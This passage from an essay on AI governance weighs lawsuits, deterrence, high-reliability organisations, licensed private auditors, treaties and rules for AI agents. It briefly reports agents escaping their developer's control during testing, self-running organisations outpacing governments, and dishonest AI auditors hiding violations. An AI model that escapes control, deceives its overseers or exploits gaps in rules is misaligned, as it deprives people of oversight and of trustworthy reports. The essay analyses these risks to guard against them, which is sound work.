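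But dates alone cannot settle the matter, because companies can respond to expected legal trouble. OpenAI's lawyers must have realised in July that lawsuits were likely. An engineer trying to prevent another break-in and a lawyer trying to limit the damages would have recommended many of the same safeguards. A better test would be whether a company goes beyond what its own engineers want, or keeps up an expensive precaution after the engineers have stopped worrying.

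An earlier case gives clearer evidence of outside pressure. In 2025 a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised children's safety with OpenAI's chief executive. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta thought the company was working urgently on changes. Here the pressure came before the company's response, but the dispute continued. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

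Investigators have also obtained information that the public lacked. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told them of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some heavily edited documents. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

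The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled people, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and it wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change those practices. An order could have more effect than the fines, because it would still bind the company when it was under pressure to hurry.

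The two sides also explain the incident differently, like Critch's two historians. Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If OpenAI is right, punishing it alone would not remove the danger and might help a rival with the same problem. That would justify regulating the others too, but it wouldn't excuse OpenAI. A successful suit could still affect the whole field through what DiMaggio and Powell call coercion, since other companies would want to avoid being sued next. The federal and European investigations also cover Anthropic, which makes them better suited to a shared problem.

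The legal fight is also an example of the kind of countermobilisation Jedlička describes. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General's office lobbied against the proposal, which failed that July. If it had passed, states might have found it harder to bring such cases.

Popular protest has had less visible effect. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and union campaigns, but he acknowledges that protests are not yet large enough to stop AI from spreading. The AI company employees who signed the July statement on pacing may have had more influence than a much larger group of outside protesters, because the companies still needed them. They would lose that influence if AI took over their research.

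### Whether resistance would come in time

Jedlička argues convincingly that people will resist, but much less convincingly that they will succeed. His main precedents are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that such revolts often had only a brief effect. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The Swing rioters did better. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and considered this the most effective machine-breaking of the century. The machines saved farmers little where labour was cheap, so farmers could give them up without being ruined. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, which implies that resistance is most likely to succeed where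 it costs least. But the AI systems that Critch fears would be extremely profitable.

Resistance must also be quick. Suppose the public becomes determined to act once AI makes 20 per cent of important decisions, and that laws take *D* years to pass and enforce. If the ratio of AI's decisions to people's doubles every *T* years, that ratio will have grown from 0.25 to

0.25 × 2^(*D* ÷ *T*)

by the time the laws take effect. The 20 per cent threshold is invented.

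| Delay *D* before laws take effect | AI's share if the ratio doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 years | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 years | 59% | 89% | 99.6% |

A five-year delay might be tolerable in the first column but would mean almost total loss in the last. Between 2023 and 2025, the ratio of American companies that use AI to those that don't doubled about every 16 months. That pace falls between the first two columns, although using AI is far from handing decisions to it. California sued only four months after the attack, but the court still has to try the case, and appeals could take years.

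Jedlička recognises some of these limits. He says a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and an advanced AI system might foresee unrest or even provoke it. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people suddenly rebelled. This last possibility is the most difficult for his argument, because by then the army, the police and the food supply might no longer depend on human cooperation.

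Jedlička also makes few predictions that could fail. A backlash against AI would fit his account, but so would the lack of one, because he could say that the future had taken another branch. He admits that he has not worked out when each social mechanism would prevail. He could start by comparing countries. If institutions matter as much as he thinks, workers who lose their jobs to AI in countries with strong unions and unemployment insurance should end up with more influence over how companies use AI than similar workers elsewhere. They should also keep that influence even when their employers face foreign competition.

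## Processes that protect people whoever runs them

Unemployment insurance keeps protecting workers long after the ministers who introduced it have left office, and a government that tries to scrap it faces opposition from the people who rely on it. Critch would count this as a useful robust agent-agnostic process. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he treats both creating safe processes and avoiding unsafe ones as a matter of choosing the right rules.

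To last as long as the competition behind the Production Web, a protective process would need similar strengths: a control loop that catches and corrects lapses, roles that many different people can fill, and some reward for filling them. Competition comes with a reward, because a company that automates sooner usually earns more. Obeying safety rules tends to cost money, so somebody has to add a reward for it.

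### Making it pay to keep a rule

Mechanism design, the economics of choosing rules, can be very simple. When two children share a cake, a parent can let one cut and the other choose. The first child cuts evenly to avoid getting the smaller piece, and this works whichever child cuts.

Rules for companies and countries usually need inspectors as well. Suppose that a company gains *G* by secretly breaking a safety rule, that inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and that it then pays a penalty *F*. Cheating is worth *G* − *pF*, so a company that cares only about money keeps the rule if

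*pF* > *G*

With a gain of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 25. If the company must also hand back the gain when inspectors catch it, a penalty above 15 is enough.

An agreement might also give its members a benefit worth *B*, such as access to advanced chips, which they lose if they are caught cheating. The condition then becomes *p*(*F* + *B*) > *G*. The last column of the table uses an invented *B* of 15.

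| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must exceed, if cheats also lose benefits worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 85 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 80% | 12.5 | No penalty needed |

Better inspection is often more useful than harsher punishment, because penalties are limited. A company worth 20 cannot pay a fine of 25, so inspectors would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it. This calculation no longer holds near the end of a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, if the winner could afterwards ignore the inspectors.

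### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems were bound to have serious accidents. Partly in response, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology but hardly ever have serious accidents. Their examples included an electricity grid, air traffic control and American aircraft carriers.

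Aircraft carriers keep operating safely even though their crews change quickly, so their safety doesn't seem to depend on particular people. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that half of a carrier's officers leave every year and that almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. Many of the newcomers are around twenty and have never worked near aircraft.

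Constant cross-checking is part of the explanation. When a plane lands, its hook catches one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable has its own engine below, which must be set for that plane's weight and speed. Separate teams set the engines while up to a dozen people around the ship listen for anything wrong. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

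Any sailor on deck who sees a danger, even the most junior, must stop flight operations without asking permission. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish false alarms and often publicly praise correct ones. This reduces the personal risk that speaking up carries in most workplaces.

The routines survive the turnover because experienced petty officers move between similar ships, many officers have served on other carriers, and newcomers arrive continually instead of all at once. Nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover even helps, since it keeps people from becoming complacent.

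So carriers pass the substitution test for individuals, but they depend on practice and on a pool of experienced people. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise. A strong captain can also change how a ship operates. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies examined units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. A robust routine may also outlast its purpose. The same work describes a gun drill with a step nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognised it as holding the horses.

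In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that people and AI in risky work must together form a high-reliability organisation. He takes five habits from research on these organisations and suggests what each would mean for AI.

| Habit | What people do | What AI systems should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting failure | Study near misses, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign of poor vigilance | Monitor themselves, their human team and their surroundings for anomalies |
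| Distrusting simple explanations | Bring in people with different training and argue over what happened | Combine different models, so that one model's error is less likely to decide the outcome |
| Watching operations | Keep a small group that always knows what is going on | Behave in ways that the team can understand and predict |
| Practising for surprises | Rehearse improvised responses | Replan with people as events unfold |
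| Letting expertise decide | Allow anyone to halt work, and pass problems to whoever understands them | Know the limits of their own expertise, and send problems to the right person |

The advice to use different models matters a lot for AI. If three checkers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a thousand, but three copies of one model that overlook the same errors still miss one in ten. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar principles to AI agents, and teams built from a single model would need them most.

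Dietterich also thinks AI should stay out of settings where the people using it cannot be highly reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition used by the South Wales Police correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check every match might handle that many false alarms, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, could not.

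It is less clear that AI laboratories could keep such habits under competition. A laboratory that lets any employee halt a training run may lose its lead, whereas an aircraft carrier doesn't lose customers when a sailor stops flights. Automation could also end the training through which each carrier crew passes its routines to the next. Trivedi and colleagues describe a future in which junior radiologists learn from AI-marked scans while their seniors lose practice, until neither group catches the errors the AI misses. Dietterich wants AI to monitor human teams for overconfidence and complacency and to have the power to halt operations. This check would be useful only while people could still judge whether the AI was right.

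### A market for regulators

Careful habits in one laboratory do little about a careless rival. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to regulate all the companies without asking governments to keep up with every technical detail. This is the competitive market in AI regulation that Critch endorsed, and it would work in four steps:

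1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
3. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fall short.

Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay the salaries that technical experts expect. If one closed, its clients would move to another.

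The obvious danger is capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. A company that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* replies that auditors have a reputation to lose, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts. But the credit-rating agencies still dominate their industry, even though they gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that issued them.

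An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can fix much of this. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a random group of factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones. This makes the experiment a direct substitution test, because the rules changed while the auditors stayed the same.

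The deterrence formula also applies to the auditors. If an auditor gains 3 by passing a bad system and loses a licence worth 30 if caught, the government needs more than a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Repeating one audit in eight would be enough if the second audit reliably exposed a false pass in the first.

American states have begun to build parts of such a system. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that creates "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for removing bad auditors. Auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law does not require companies to hire an auditor, or stop them from switching to a more lenient one the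 following year.

Under the law, an audit is also relevant in court but does not settle a case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that an earlier version would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and it would have removed lawsuits as a second check if the certifier was wrong.

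Illinois has gone further than California by requiring developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills. California has set up a register of AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

Checking the results is harder for AI than for factory smoke. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that measure what assessors want to know remains very difficult. Disasters are also too rare to reveal a bad regulator in time. Suppose the government accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and a careless regulator lets it rise to 1 in 100. That regulator still has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster.

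A compulsory system with several auditors and random assignment should survive the loss of any one company or auditor. A change of governing party is a greater threat, because a new majority could repeal the law or appoint officials who never withdraw a licence. The auditors would then have a commercial reason to defend the system, though perhaps only the requirement that companies pay them.

### Agreements between countries

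No government can license regulators for the whole world, so countries would need an agreement that they want to keep. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how this can work. It set dates for cutting production and use, and barred members from trading the chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries had extra time to make the cuts, and from the early 1990s richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs.

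The trade ban made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country 5 units, and staying out costs it 0.1 units for every member it can no longer trade with. Staying out then costs 2 units when there are 20 members and 10 units when there are 100. Once there are more than 50 members, even a country that doesn't care about the ozone layer is better off joining. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions changed countries' incentives in this way. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the agreement.

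The agreement has also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Another team traced around half or somewhat more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back sharply. Almost every government that signed in 1987 had left office by then, so the process did not depend on the governments that founded it.

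The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that efforts to govern AI may lack. Industry could develop affordable substitutes for CFCs, and anyone with the right instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Compliance depended on who governed, because *p* and *F* were both close to zero. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, while Soviet leaders expanded theirs. The convention therefore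 failed the substitution test from the start, even though many countries have honoured it.

Current proposals for AI differ mainly in how they would detect and punish cheating. Some people want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to enforce bans on specified AI systems. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed an international agency that would test models and accredit national regulators. The plan would reserve the best chips for countries that accept oversight.

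Under Belfield's chip rule, as under the Montreal trade ban, countries gain by staying in the agreement. The rule would weaken as China learned to make its own advanced chips. It differs from the present American export controls, which give a Chinese company little reason to accept inspection because good behaviour would not restore its access to chips.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead. In 2025 they predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that looked likely to win lasting dominance, first through cyberattacks and in extreme cases by bombing data centres. They wanted governments to stabilise this deterrence by agreeing on it in advance. Its strength is that it would not depend on goodwill or on any particular leader. But it also deters major threats with major threats, as in Critch's Flash War, and a mistaken report of a secret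 project could start a conflict.

All these proposals depend on someone detecting forbidden projects. Large data centres are easy to find, but Epoch AI could estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus only within a wide range, and satellite images can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers. Inspectors inside the building could learn much more, but even they would have to look for smaller projects over time. If the number of chips needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, and any limit on chips would have to fall just as quickly.

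A change of government is a further risk. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020 without facing a trade penalty, then rejoined in 2021 after a new president took office. An AI agreement that members could leave as easily would protect people only while the leaders of the leading countries supported it.

### Rules for AI agents

Agreements between countries would do little about the everyday dealings of millions of AI agents. People who trade with strangers rely on names, contracts and courts, and agents mostly lack all three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes governance for agents as only beginning to emerge, with practices for systems of many agents among the least developed. The report, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents' risks, including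 traceable identities, auditable records, a way to interrupt the agent, and stability when many agents interact.

Identity and liability would work together. Every agent would carry a credential linked to a person or company, so that anyone the agent harmed could find the owner and sue. The owner, or its insurer, would then have a reason to choose safer agents and supervise them. In the deterrence formula, traceable identity raises *p* and liability supplies *F*. The penalty has to reach someone it would deter, because an agent has no money and its owner can delete it and start another. For the same reason, a bad record should follow the owner rather than the agent.

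Criminals would still run agents without credentials, especially on models that anyone can download. Banks, shops and websites could refuse to deal with these agents, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade with outsiders. In Critch's fast version of the Production Web, self-running organisations make deals with almost every major company before governments react. A rule that made companies liable for dealing with an ownerless agent would have given them a reason to check whether each agent had an owner. The penalty would have had to be high, because the deals were very profitable.

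Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company with a million dollars can lose only that million, even if it causes a billion dollars of damage. Compulsory insurance helps, because an insurer with more to lose will check the company's precautions. But no insurer can pay for the end of civilisation, and no victim would be left to sue, so dangers on that scale need limits that apply before any harm occurs.

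Somebody must also be responsible for the system as a whole. Naming a safety lead helped teams of agents with one owner. For agents with different owners, the nearest equivalent is the operator of the platform they use, such as an exchange or a booking site. An operator can shut out an agent that misbehaves or slow all of them down, as the exchange did when it paused trading during the flash crash. This protection would remain if the models or agents changed, but it might not last under a new operator, who might prefer the fees from faster trading. Regulators could make this responsibility a condition of running the platform.

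Such rules will need frequent revision. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI systems can change in days while laws and organisations take months or years, and that other actors respond to every new system. An agent that earns more by finding gaps in a rule will tend to find them. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that arrangements keep working only while the people affected accept them as legitimate. A technically perfect identity scheme could collapse if people saw it as a tool of surveillance or a way for large companies to keep out small ones.

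### Whether other research would do more good

Christiano expected that AI serving its owners faithfully would prevent most of the harm in Critch's stories, so he thought research on aligning single systems deserved more attention than Critch gave it. He also expected reasonably well-aligned AI systems to face much the same cooperation problems as people. In his view, improving existing institutions would generally do more good than technical research on how groups of learning machines behave.

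Critch agreed that the two kinds of cooperation problem are similar, but thought Christiano undervalued technical work. New technology can let people make agreements that were impractical before, and Critch gave the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically once its conditions are met. He argued that cooperation alone was not enough, because the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, which takes skill at both.

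The protective designs support his point, because better alignment would make most of these rules more reliable. As AI systems become too fast and numerous for people to inspect, other AI systems will do much of the auditing. If those auditors are dishonest, the chance of detecting a violation may be close to zero while officials believe it is high.

Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. Better rules might help with harms of that kind sooner than better alignment research. For AI much more capable than its inspectors, suitable methods may not exist yet, so penalties could not make companies use them.
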